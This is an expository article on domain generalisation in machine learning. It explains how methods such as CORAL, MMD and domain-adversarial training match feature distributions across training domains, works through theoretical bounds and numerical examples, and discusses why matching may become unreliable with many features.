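# Matching feature distributions across training domains, and why it becomes unreliable in high dimensions

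## Domain generalisation and the idea of matching features

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it works on a source that was not in the training data. Each source is called a domain, and can be a style of picture, a hospital, a patient or a recording device. Formally, a domain is a probability distribution over inputs and their labels.

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a collection of 9,991 images that has become a standard test case. It has four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches) and the same seven categories in each: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Researchers train a network on three domains and test it on the fourth. A network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons recognised 54.07% of the sketches, where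 random guessing gets about 14%. With photographs as the unseen domain, the same procedure reached 87.70%. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) later reported 79.1% on sketches and 97.8% on photographs with a larger network and heavier data augmentation, which still leaves a gap of almost nineteen points between the two domains.

In domain generalisation, unlike domain adaptation, the model has no examples from the test domain during training, not even unlabelled ones. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, motivate this harder setting with the example of software that sorts the cells in a patient's blood sample into types. Cell populations vary a great deal between patients, so an adaptation method would have to retrain for every new patient.

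### Two ways for domains to differ

Domains can differ in their inputs or in how labels depend on inputs. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, write this as an exact sum, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(input, label; domain) = I(input; domain) + I(label; domain | input)

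The term I(input; domain) measures covariate shift, which is how much information an input carries about its domain. This shift is large in PACS because sketches and photographs are easy to tell apart, but a giraffe has the same label in both. The term I(label; domain | input) measures concept shift, which is how much information the domain adds about the label once the input is known. Colored MNIST, a synthetic dataset of tinted handwritten digits, was designed to have concept shift. Colour predicts the label with 80% accuracy in one training domain and 90% in the other, while shape predicts it with only 75% accuracy. In the test domain, colour's accuracy falls to 10%. Colour is therefore a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training domains but not reliably elsewhere. In Dong and colleagues' runs, ordinary training reached 86.4% accuracy on the training domains and 14.0% on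 the test domain.

No single model can fully repair the damage done by concept shift. A predictor that receives only the input has no way to tell which domain's rule applies, and Dong and colleagues prove that the amount of concept shift sets a lower bound on its average loss. It is less obvious why covariate shift does harm, since labels depend on inputs in the same way in every domain. Muandet and colleagues explain that real models are approximations. When a model cannot represent the true relation exactly, training favours the approximation that works best where the training inputs lie, and this may fit poorly where a new domain's inputs lie.

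### The common objective

A neural classifier has two parts. One turns an input into a vector of d numbers, its features, and the other is a final classifier that turns the features into a label. In ResNet-50, the network that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used on PACS, d is 2,048. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains both parts to make the average loss over the m training domains small, and does nothing else. Distribution matching adds a penalty:

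(L₁ + … + Lₘ)/m + λ · D(P₁, …, Pₘ)

Here Lₑ is the average loss on domain e, Pₑ is the distribution of the features in that domain, and D is a distance that equals zero when all m distributions are identical. Methods differ mainly in their choice of D. For example, CORAL (correlation alignment) compares means and covariances, while MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) uses a similarity function called a kernel. Because Pₑ itself is unknown, these methods all estimate the penalty at each training step from a batch of b examples per domain.

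The weight λ sets the trade-off between reducing classification loss and making features more similar across domains. At λ = 0 the objective is ERM. At very large λ, the network can end up outputting the same vector for every input, so its features match perfectly across domains but contain no information about the input.

In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) report a small synthetic experiment with three input variables, one depending on the label, one on the domain, and one on both. They trained an encoder at several values of λ, the weight on the matching penalty. At λ = 10, a linear classifier could no longer predict the domain from the features (50% accuracy, which is chance), but another could barely predict the label either (54.2%). They attribute this to a strong correlation between label and domain, but in their equations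 the two are drawn independently. The variable that depends only on the label already has the same distribution in both domains, and a classifier using it alone would be right about 69% of the time. Training with a heavy penalty therefore failed to find features that were perfectly matched and much more useful. At least in this case, some of the apparent trade-off between matching and accuracy came from the network discarding useful information unnecessarily.

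### Why matching might help

The intuition is that if a feature has the same distribution in photographs, paintings and cartoons, it may describe the giraffe rather than the style of the image, and so may have the same distribution in sketches. A classifier that relies on such features would then receive values in the new domain similar to those it was trained on.

A more formal argument comes from domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take a two-class problem with a source domain S and a target domain T, and prove that every classifier h in a given class satisfies

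error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ Δ(S, T) + J

To get the divergence Δ, take any two classifiers from the class and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. Δ is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. J is the joint error: the smallest total error, summed over both domains, that any one classifier in the class can achieve. (Ben-David and colleagues write it λ, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight.)

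To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves J. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½Δ, and the rate on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there. Adding these inequalities gives the bound, because the source and target error rates of h* sum to J.

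The bound is useful because estimating Δ requires no task labels. One marks the source examples 0 and the target examples 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The better it does, the larger the divergence. The bound also applies when h works on features instead of raw inputs, and a network can learn its features. If it learns features that make the domains indistinguishable while keeping source error low, two of the three terms are small. The third term, J, also depends on the features, but nothing in the common objective controls it.

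Computing the estimate from b examples per domain adds a further term to the bound. This term grows with the capacity of the class of classifiers, which for linear classifiers increases with the number of features. With 2,048 features and b = 32, the term is about 92, although the error rate being bounded cannot exceed 1. Bringing the term below 1 would take nearly a million examples from each domain. The formula covers the worst case, so the bound guarantees nothing at ordinary batch sizes, but matching may still work there.

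### What changes when the target is unseen

In domain generalisation there is no T to sample from, so nobody can estimate Δ(S, T) or reduce it directly. Many methods applied the same argument anyway. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) examines whether the original bound justifies one popular version of matching in this setting, and concludes that the application "may not be as straightforward as it seems".

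Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, supply a bound made for the purpose. They start by conceding that no method can generalise to every possible domain, because for any fixed classifier one can construct a distribution on which it does badly. They then consider mixtures of the training domains. To sample from a mixture, pick a training domain at random with fixed probabilities and draw an example from it. For an unseen domain U, their bound reads

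error_U(h) ≤ weighted average of training-domain errors + γ + ε + labelling mismatch

Here γ is the distance from U to the nearest mixture, and ε is the largest divergence between any two training domains. The mismatch term measures how much the labelling rule in U differs from the rule in that mixture, and it is zero when there is no concept shift. The bound relies on the lemma that if every pair of training domains is within ε of each other, so is every pair of their mixtures.

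Matching reduces ε but does not directly affect γ, which is the main difficulty for a domain like sketches. Every draw from a mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons is a photograph, a painting or a cartoon, so no choice of probabilities will produce a line drawing. Measured in pixels, sketches are far from every mixture, and the bound guarantees very little. The hope is that γ, measured in features, shrinks along with ε, but matching does not guarantee this. Once the training domains match perfectly, all their mixtures are the same distribution, and γ is the distance from that distribution to the features of sketches, which are not used to compute the penalty.

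There is some evidence for this hope. Albuquerque and colleagues trained a matching network on PACS and found that the divergence between the unseen domain and the training domains also fell in most cases. Average accuracy rose from 71.61% with ERM to 73.55%, and accuracy on sketches rose from 61.40% to 66.19%, though accuracy on photographs fell by about two points. But they had chosen which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on the unseen domain. When they chose by accuracy on the training domains instead, as a real user would have to, their method's average dropped to 65.56%.

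Dong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming that training and test domains all come from one underlying distribution over domains. They ask how likely it is that the risk on the test domains exceeds the average over all domains by more than a chosen margin. Two quantities limit that probability. The first is the covariate shift that remains in the features, meaning how much they still reveal about the domain. The second is the smallest risk that any function of those features could achieve, which is high if the labels are noisy or if the features have lost the information that the label depends on. The network with constant outputs removes all the covariate shift but makes the smallest achievable risk high.

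The covariate shift in the theorem covers all domains, including those the model will never train on, so the theorem does not directly justify matching features across the training domains. The training domains have to substitute for the rest, and Dong and colleagues show that they do this well to the extent that the trained weights depend little on which domains were in the training set. They propose to reduce this dependence by also matching the gradients of the loss across domains, and conclude that matching features alone is not sufficient.

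Under either bound, similarity among the training domains implies good performance on a new domain only with some assumption about how the new domain relates to them. Chevalley and colleagues, who propose a matching method themselves, say that without such assumptions, theory gives no reason to expect matching the training domains to help. More recent work has not removed this requirement. The bound in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) contains a distance between the target and a mixture of training domains. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, call the unrestricted problem infeasible and require every domain's features to stay close to a common reference distribution.

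### From kernels to deep networks, and three charges

Blanchard and colleagues formalised the problem in 2011, with the blood-cell task as their application. In 2013, Muandet and colleagues named it domain generalisation and introduced the first method for finding features common to all domains. Their algorithm, domain-invariant component analysis, represents each domain as a point in a space defined by a kernel and measures how widely the points scatter around their mean. With a suitable kernel, the scatter is zero only if all the domains have the same distribution. The algorithm then finds a projection of the data that makes the scatter small while preserving the relation between input and label. The projection is onto a low-dimensional subspace, so this first method already compared domains in only a few dimensions.

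Later methods moved the penalty inside deep networks and applied it to the whole feature vector. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey, sorts work on invariant features into kernel methods, adversarial training, explicit alignment and invariant risk minimisation (which requires the same best classifier in every domain, not the same feature distribution). But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms under equal conditions, including four matching methods, carefully tuned ERM did as well as any other.

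People have offered several explanations. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the structure shared by training domains often mixes real semantics with spurious correlations. Much recent work also builds on large pretrained models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that forcing these models' features to be identical across domains could erase useful knowledge from pretraining. Neither explanation involves the number of features.

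Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching*, do blame the number of features. They make three charges against methods that match feature distributions, naming CORAL and CausIRL (a method that matches random mixtures of the training domains):

1. High-dimensional feature spaces are sparse, so estimates of the statistics being compared are unreliable, and the matching suffers.
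2. Many of the dimensions may be irrelevant or redundant, and the noise they add obscures how similar or different the domains really are.
3. Computation becomes more expensive as the number of dimensions grows, which makes the methods less effective.

All three are plausible. Nguyen and colleagues support them by citing Bellman on dynamic programming and two papers on nearest-neighbour search, by Indyk and Motwani and by Muja and Lowe, none of which is about penalties on a network's features. In the main text's experiments, they compare their own method, which matches the distribution of a single number (the loss), with CORAL, MMD and others. These methods differ in many ways besides dimension, and none of those experiments varies d while keeping the method fixed.

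## Matching means and covariances with CORAL

CORAL, the first of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues criticise, compares domains by the covariances of their features, which measure how the features vary together. The covariance of two features is the average, over all examples, of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the features tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A feature's covariance with itself is its variance. For d features, the covariances fill a d × d table called the covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal.

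Take two features that both have mean 0 and variance 1 in two domains, S and T. Their covariance is +0.9 in S and −0.9 in T:

C_S = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]  C_T = [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

Each feature may have exactly the same distribution in both domains even though the two features are correlated differently. In a plot of one feature against the other, the points from S lie close to the rising diagonal and those from T close to the falling one. This difference can make a classifier fail. Suppose the features are normally distributed and a classifier predicts "giraffe" whenever their sum exceeds 1. The sum has variance 3.8 in S and 0.2 in T, so the classifier predicts "giraffe" for about 30% of the examples in S and about 1% of those in T.

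### Whitening and recolouring

CORAL was originally a method for domain adaptation, where unlabelled examples from the target domain are available. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) motivates it with the example of Western films. Most people in these films wear hats, so features that detect heads and hats may be correlated, and a classifier trained on other images should account for this.

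Their method transforms the source features once, before any classifier is trained. It first rescales every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 in each domain, so that only the covariances between different features still need aligning. It then multiplies each source example x by two matrices:

x → x · C_S^(−1/2) · C_T^(1/2)

The first multiplication, whitening, removes all correlations from the source features. The second, recolouring, gives them the correlations of the target. A classifier trained on the transformed source features and the source labels then works directly on the target features. In the two-feature example, the variance along the rising diagonal is 1.9 in S and 0.1 in T, and these values are swapped along the falling diagonal. Together, the two steps therefore shrink the source data by a factor of about 4.4 along the rising diagonal and stretch it by the same factor along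 the falling one.

Sun and colleagues argue that simply whitening both domains fails because the domains probably occupy different subspaces. If one domain varies in some direction and the other does not, whitening cannot create the missing variation.

Whitening also requires the source features to vary in every direction, which is impossible when there are fewer examples than features. One of their cases had 795 source examples and 4,096 features. They derive an exact solution, but in practice they add the identity matrix to both covariance matrices, which reduces the method to four lines of code. Accuracy was similar on the two pairs of domains where they compared this with the exact solution. Adding the identity matrix makes the alignment incomplete, mainly in directions where the variance is small. In the two-feature example, it changes the source correlation from +0.9 to about +0.46,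 well short of the target's −0.9.

### Deep CORAL's penalty

The linear method takes the features as given. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the mismatch into a penalty, so that a network can reduce it while learning its features:

ℓ = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, so the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of C_S − C_T. In the example, this difference matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 1.8 in both off-diagonal entries. The squares sum to 6.48 and 4d² is 16, so the loss is 0.405. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) applies the formula unchanged to networks that learn from simulated radiation spectra and must then work on a new domain.

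One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images, and run both through the same network.
2. Compute the average classification loss on the source batch.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of each batch, and from the two matrices compute ℓ.
4. Multiply ℓ by the weight λ, add it to the classification loss, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

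The gradient in step 4 shows what the penalty does to individual examples. For a source example with features x, in a batch of b examples with mean x̄, it is

(C_S − C_T)(x − x̄) / (d²(b − 1))

and for a target example it has the opposite sign. Training moves features against the gradient. In the example, a source point at (1, 1) moves towards the mean, while one at (1, −1) moves away from it. The source data therefore contract along the rising diagonal and spread along the falling one, and the target data do the reverse. In linear CORAL, only the source moves.

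These gradients sum to zero over a batch, so the penalty does not directly move a domain's mean. If the features in two domains differ only by a constant offset, ℓ is zero however large the offset is. Linear CORAL avoids this problem by first normalizing every feature to mean 0, but the Deep CORAL loss has no such step.

### Collapse and shrinkage

A network that gives the same output for every input makes ℓ zero, along with any other matching penalty. Sun and Saenko rely on the classification loss to prevent this collapse, since such a network can do no better than predict how common each class is. Their experiment has 31 categories. Assuming equally many images of each, the network's accuracy would be 1 in 31 and its classification loss at least ln 31, or about 3.4. They chose λ so that the classification loss and the CORAL loss were roughly equal at the end of training.

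The classification loss gives weaker protection against shrinkage. Multiplying all features by s multiplies their covariances by s² and ℓ by s⁴. Halving the features in the example cuts ℓ from 0.405 to 0.025, although the correlations are still +0.9 and −0.9. If a linear classifier follows the penalised features, it can double its weights and make exactly the same predictions as before, so ℓ falls by 94% with no real improvement in matching.

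Sun and Saenko partly avoided this problem by applying the penalty to the network's final outputs, the class scores. No later layer can undo the shrinkage there, so smaller scores mean less confident predictions. Scale still complicates their finding that the CORAL distance between the domains became at least 100 times larger when they trained without the penalty than with it. Scores that were 3.2 times larger would produce a hundredfold difference even if the correlations were the same.

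### When two moments are enough

Means are the first moments of a distribution, and variances and covariances are its second central moments. Two distributions can have the same first and second moments and still differ. For example, the standard normal distribution and the uniform distribution between −√3 and √3 both have mean 0 and variance 1. CORAL could not distinguish them even with unlimited data, although about 8% of the normal distribution lies outside the uniform distribution's range.

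The difference can matter to a classifier. Suppose two classifiers predict "giraffe" when a feature exceeds a threshold, which is −0.8 for one and 0.8 for the other. They disagree on exactly the examples between the two thresholds, which make up 58% of the normal distribution and 46% of the uniform one. The divergence term ½Δ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is therefore at least 0.11, although CORAL's penalty is zero.

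Less regular distributions can be much further apart. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in one domain. In the other domain, it is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. Two classifiers, one with its threshold at −0.5 and the other at 0.5, never disagree in the first domain but disagree on 75% of examples in the second.

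One remedy is to match more moments. Grubinger, Natschläger and colleagues (2017) proposed also matching the averages of higher powers of each feature's deviation from its mean. The fourth power is enough to distinguish the normal distribution from the uniform one, because its average is 3 for the normal and 1.8 for the uniform.

Whether the higher moments matter depends on the predictor and the loss. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which matching a chosen set of statistics is enough. The condition concerns the loss between any two predictors in the class, computed at each input x by treating one's prediction as the correct answer for the other. If this loss is always a constant plus a weighted sum of the matched statistics, its average is the same in both domains. Each pair of predictors then disagrees equally in both domains,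 so the divergence between the domains is zero.

Linear predictors with squared loss satisfy this condition. The loss of a predictor with weights w against one with weights v is ((w − v)·x)², a weighted sum of products of pairs of features. The average product of two features equals their covariance plus the product of their means, so matching means and covariances exactly is sufficient for any number of features d. For these predictors, any harm due purely to a large d must come from estimating the means and covariances or from the computation this requires.

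Amoukou and colleagues' bound requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality. Squared loss does not, since the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The square root of the average squared error does obey it, so the proof of Ben-David and colleagues' bound carries over to that measure. When the divergence is zero, a linear predictor's root-mean-square error on the target is therefore at most its error on the source plus the joint error J, measured in the same way, which matching still does not control.

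Matching the mean and covariance is also enough, for every predictor and loss, if the features are normally distributed in all domains, because these two moments fully determine a normal distribution. Image classifiers usually meet neither condition. They predict classes and use a different loss (cross-entropy), and the features of a ResNet-50 cannot be exactly normal because they are never negative. For these networks, CORAL is an approximation even with unlimited data. It may still be useful, since the distributions on which it fails completely are rather contrived.

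### The Office experiment

Sun and Saenko tested Deep CORAL on Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object in images from Amazon, a DSLR camera and a webcam. They used each of these three domains as the source for each of the others, starting from a network pretrained on a large general collection of images. Average target accuracy over the six combinations was 70.1% without adaptation, 72.1% with Deep CORAL, and 70.4% with linear CORAL and a separate linear classifier.

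The gain varied widely. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.4% when the source was Amazon and the target was the webcam, but by no more than 0.3 points for transfer in either direction between the DSLR camera and the webcam, where it was already above 95%. Sun and Saenko used all the target images, without their labels, during training, so they tested the network on the same domain whose covariances it had learned to match.

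Sun and Saenko matched 31 class scores per image, using batches of 128. The number of scores depended on the number of categories, not the width of the network.

### The move to domain generalisation

Domain generalisation has no target batch, so the penalty compares the training domains with one another. All of these domains have labels, so the classification loss covers every one of them. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) gives a version of the penalty that compares only the covariances of each pair of domains. *WILDS* (2020), which introduces a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, describes CORAL as penalising differences in both means and covariances. DomainBed, the software Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare algorithms, also matches both, so it penalises constant offsets between domains, which Deep CORAL does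 not.

The exact formula is clearest from code. *experiments.algorithms.deepCORAL*, a program file whose penalty function is adapted from DomainBed's, computes the following for each pair of domains e and f, where μ is the vector of feature means:

‖μ_e − μ_f‖² / d + ‖C_e − C_f‖² / d²

It then averages the result over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs. With the three training domains of PACS, there are three pairs.

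Without Deep CORAL's factor of 4, the two-feature example gives 1.62 instead of 0.405, but a smaller λ has the same effect as that factor. The divisors d and d² matter more. Suppose the mean of every feature differs by 0.1 between two domains. The first term is then 0.01, whatever d is. If instead every variance differs by 0.1 and all other covariances agree, the second term is 0.01/d. For 2,048 features, that is about 0.000005, or 2,048 times smaller than the first term was for the same difference in means.

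A change in a single pair of features barely affects the penalty. If two features had a correlation of +0.9 in one domain and −0.9 in the other, and the other 2,046 features matched perfectly, the penalty would be about 0.0000015. The usual choice of λ does not make up for this. The software released with *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which is based on DomainBed, uses a default CORAL weight of 1 and a search range of 0.1 to 10, with no adjustment for d. At those weights, differences in covariance have a noticeable effect only if they are large or affect many of the matrix's four million entries. This effect of dimension comes from the formula itself and would remain if every covariance were known exactly, but it is easy to change by giving the covariance term its own weight.

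The amount of data per feature changed even more. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments on photographs and drawings, CORAL matches the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 using, by default, batches of 32 examples from each domain. Their hyperparameter search covers batch sizes from 8 to 45.

| | Deep CORAL on Office | CORAL in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers matched per image (d) | 31 class scores | 2,048 features |
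| Batch size (b) | 128 | 32 per domain |
| Examples per number matched | about 4 | 1/64 |
| Distinct entries in each covariance matrix | 496 | 2,098,176 |

Each step of the domain-generalisation version therefore estimates about 4,200 times as many variances and covariances from a quarter as many examples, so sampling error can be much larger. But the two settings also differ in the layer they match, the network they use and whether the target domain is available. If CORAL helps less in domain generalisation than it did on Office, that alone does not show that the number of features is the cause.

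## Matching whole distributions with kernels and adversaries

CORAL cannot distinguish two distributions with the same means and covariances, even with unlimited data. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can, if its kernel is suitable. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, as a biologist might before pooling measurements of the same tissue from two laboratories.

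### Average similarities

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two examples are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. MMD combines three average similarities:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here E denotes an average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. If P and Q are the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

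Suppose there is a single feature and each domain has two examples, S = {0, 1} and T = {2, 3}. With σ = 1, the kernel's values at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011.

- Within S, counting each example's similarity to itself, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803. It is the same within T.
- Between S and T, the distances are 2, 3, 1 and 2, so the average is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222.
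- MMD² is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.162.

Regrouping the same four numbers as {0, 2} and {1, 3} makes the domains overlap. The averages become 0.568 within each domain and 0.458 between them, and MMD² falls to 0.220.

### Why zero means equal

The Gaussian kernel places a bell-shaped curve on each example. The average of these curves over a domain is the domain's mean embedding. MMD is a distance between the mean embeddings of two domains, so it is zero only if the embeddings are identical.

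The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that two different distributions never have the same embedding. Averaging the Gaussian bells blurs the distribution, which weakens fine detail more than broad shape. But the blur multiplies every frequency by a positive number, so it never erases any detail completely, and in principle one could reverse it to recover the distribution.

In the earlier example, a feature is −1 or 1 in one domain and −2, 0 or 2 in the other, with equal means and variances. CORAL's penalty is zero, but MMD² with σ = 1 is 0.148.

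MMD can also be defined as the largest difference between a function's average in one domain and its average in the other, over a certain class of functions of the features. The class excludes functions that are too large or too jagged. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a normal and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance. The function that produces the largest difference is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass, and positive in between.

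### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth determines which differences MMD can detect in practice. For the two groupings above, MMD² changes as follows:

| σ | {0, 1} against {2, 3} | {0, 2} against {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.162 | 0.220 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.010 |

At σ = 0.1, each example resembles only itself, so the two groupings look the same. At σ = 10, all examples look alike, and MMD² is roughly the squared difference between the means divided by σ², with almost no contribution from other differences. In the example where only the means and variances agree, MMD² drops from 0.148 to about 0.00000002.

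Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between examples in the combined sample, which they call a heuristic compromise between the two extremes. This choice also helps when MMD is a training penalty. Dividing all features by 10 has the same effect as multiplying σ by 10, so if σ is fixed, a network can cut the penalty from 1.162 to 0.039 just by shrinking its features. Setting σ to the median distance prevents this, because the median shrinks along with the features.

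A common alternative is to sum several kernels with fixed bandwidths. Chevalley and colleagues' published code uses seven Gaussian kernels, with σ from about 0.02 to 22. These cover many scales, but squared distance is a sum over features, so the number of features affects which of the seven kernels are sensitive to differences in distance.

### Biased and unbiased estimates

The calculations above include each example's similarity to itself, which is always 1. This gives the biased estimate, which tends to be too high. The unbiased estimate leaves out these self-pairs and averages over the remaining pairs.

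There are three ways to split 0, 1, 2 and 3 into two pairs. If the split is random, there is no real difference between the domains, but the biased estimate still averages 0.65 over the three splits. The unbiased estimate averages exactly zero, so it must be negative for some splits. For {0, 2} against {1, 3}, it is −0.645.

When two domains have the same distribution, the biased estimate is on average (2/b)(1 − k̄), where b is the number of examples per domain and k̄ is the average similarity between two independent examples. With b = 32 and a single Gaussian kernel, this is at most 1/16. This bias is small, but it affects training because a network can reduce it by making all its features more alike, even if the domains already match. Chevalley and colleagues' code uses the biased estimate.

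### The link to CORAL

Other kernels compare less than the whole distribution. With k(x, y) = (1 + x·y)², MMD becomes

MMD² = 2‖μ_e − μ_f‖² + ‖M_e − M_f‖²

where μ is a domain's mean feature vector and M is the matrix of average products of pairs of features. If the means agree, M_e − M_f equals the difference between the covariance matrices, and MMD² is CORAL's penalty without its divisor. In the earlier example with correlations of +0.9 and −0.9, both calculations give 6.48. Sun and colleagues pointed out this similarity when they introduced CORAL.

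*CPDA* (2026), which proposes a matching method for time series, places both penalties in a wider family. A linear kernel matches only means, and polynomial features up to degree p match moments up to order p. A Gaussian kernel includes moments of every order, but a large σ gives the higher orders very little weight.

### Kernel matching in domain generalisation

To compare m domains at once, Muandet and colleagues take the variance of the domains' mean embeddings:

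V = (1/m) Σ ‖embedding of domain e − average embedding‖²

Nguyen and colleagues write the variance V as the average MMD² between each domain and the pool of all m domains. This equals the average MMD² over all pairs of domains, multiplied by (m − 1)/(2m). With three training domains, the factor is 1/3. Penalising V is therefore the same as penalising the average pairwise MMD² with a different λ.

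Muandet and colleagues' algorithm, domain-invariant component analysis, finds its projection by solving an eigenvalue problem, without gradient descent. They prove a bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss on new domains. The bound grows with V and with the complexity of the projection.

Their results on blood cells were modest. They trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier) on pooled data from 10 patients and tested it on 20 others. With 1,000 cells per patient, accuracy was 94.16% with the projection and 93.57% without it. With 100 cells per patient, it was 91.37% with the projection and 91.68% without it. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The gain was larger when they tested on one patient at a time and used a classifier that also took each patient's distribution into account. Accuracy was then 94.80% with the projection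 and 93.19% without it.

Muandet and colleagues suggested adding V to a training objective so that the features and the classifier could be learned together. Li, Pan and colleagues did something similar with a neural network in *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning* (2018). Their method, MMD-AAE, builds on the adversarial autoencoder. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses an input into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the input from that code. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015) added another network, the adversary, which learns to distinguish these codes from random samples of a chosen distribution, the prior. The encoder learns to produce codes that the adversary can't distinguish from those samples.

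MMD-AAE adds an MMD penalty that pulls the training domains' codes towards one another, while the adversary pulls them all towards a fixed prior. The prior is meant to keep the codes from fitting the training domains too closely. But the adversary is trained without codes from unseen domains, so nothing forces those codes to follow the prior.

The algorithm called MMD in DomainBed is simpler than MMD-AAE, because it keeps the classification loss and the MMD penalty but has no reconstruction, prior or adversary. Its scores, including a very low one on the large DomainNet dataset, therefore don't measure MMD-AAE's performance.

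### A learned distance

Adversarial matching can also replace the kernel altogether. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the best-known method, DANN, which was designed for domain adaptation. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014), an earlier paper on the method, motivates it with a divergence closely related to the Δ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which depends on how well a class of classifiers can tell two domains apart. In domain generalisation, a training step goes as follows:

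1. Run a batch from each training domain through the feature network.
2. From the same features, one classifier predicts the label and another predicts the domain.
3. Update each classifier to reduce its own loss.
4. Update the feature network to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss, with λ setting the balance.

A gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier makes this easy to implement. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass.

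To see why this acts as a distance, suppose that all m domains are equally common and that the domain classifier is the best possible one. Its average loss is then

ln m − I(features; domain)

where I is mutual information. This is Dong and colleagues' measure of covariate shift, applied to features instead of inputs. If the features reveal nothing about the domain, the loss is ln m, or about 1.10 for three domains. If they reveal the domain perfectly, the loss is zero. Raising the loss therefore makes the domains more alike. With two domains, I is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Chevalley and colleagues identify as the quantity that an optimal adversary measures.

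A real domain classifier detects only the differences it can represent. Suppose a linear classifier is trained with the standard logistic loss to separate two equally common domains. If the domains have the same mean features, the best weights are all zero, and the classifier does no better than chance however much the distributions differ in other ways. DANN with a linear domain classifier can therefore end up matching only means, which is less than CORAL does. A domain classifier with hidden layers can detect more kinds of differences.

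### How adversarial training stalls

Training can stall when the domain classifier is too good. Suppose the feature is always 0 in one domain and always θ in the other. A perfect classifier separates them for any θ other than zero, so moving the domains closer doesn't reduce the divergence, which stays at ln 2 until they coincide. Neural networks have a milder version of this problem. For given classifier weights, the gradient that reaches an example's features is proportional to the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong domain. If the classifier assigns 99.9% probability to the correct domain, this gradient is 500 times smaller than if it assigned 50% to each of two domains.

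If the domain classifier is instead too weak, its accuracy can fall to chance while the domains still differ, and it then gives the feature network no training signal to reduce the remaining difference.

Training the two networks against each other can also fail to converge. Let θ be the gap between two domains and w the weight of a linear adversary that is trained to increase wθ, while the feature network is trained to reduce it. If both take small gradient steps at the same time, the point (θ, w) slowly spirals outwards around the origin.

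According to conditions cited by Chevalley and colleagues, adversarial training converges if both networks have enough capacity and the adversary is trained to its optimum after every update of the other network. Practical training rarely meets the second condition. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) derives a corrected version of the original training method from a broader family of divergences. MMD needs no adversarial network because a formula gives its best separating function directly, but the user has to choose the kernel in advance.

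### Conditioning on the label

DANN and MMD both compare all the features in one domain with all those in another, which causes problems when a class is more common in one domain than in the other. If 80% of the photographs but only 20% of the sketches show giraffes, features that identify giraffes perfectly must be distributed differently in the two domains, and matching their distributions would destroy useful information.

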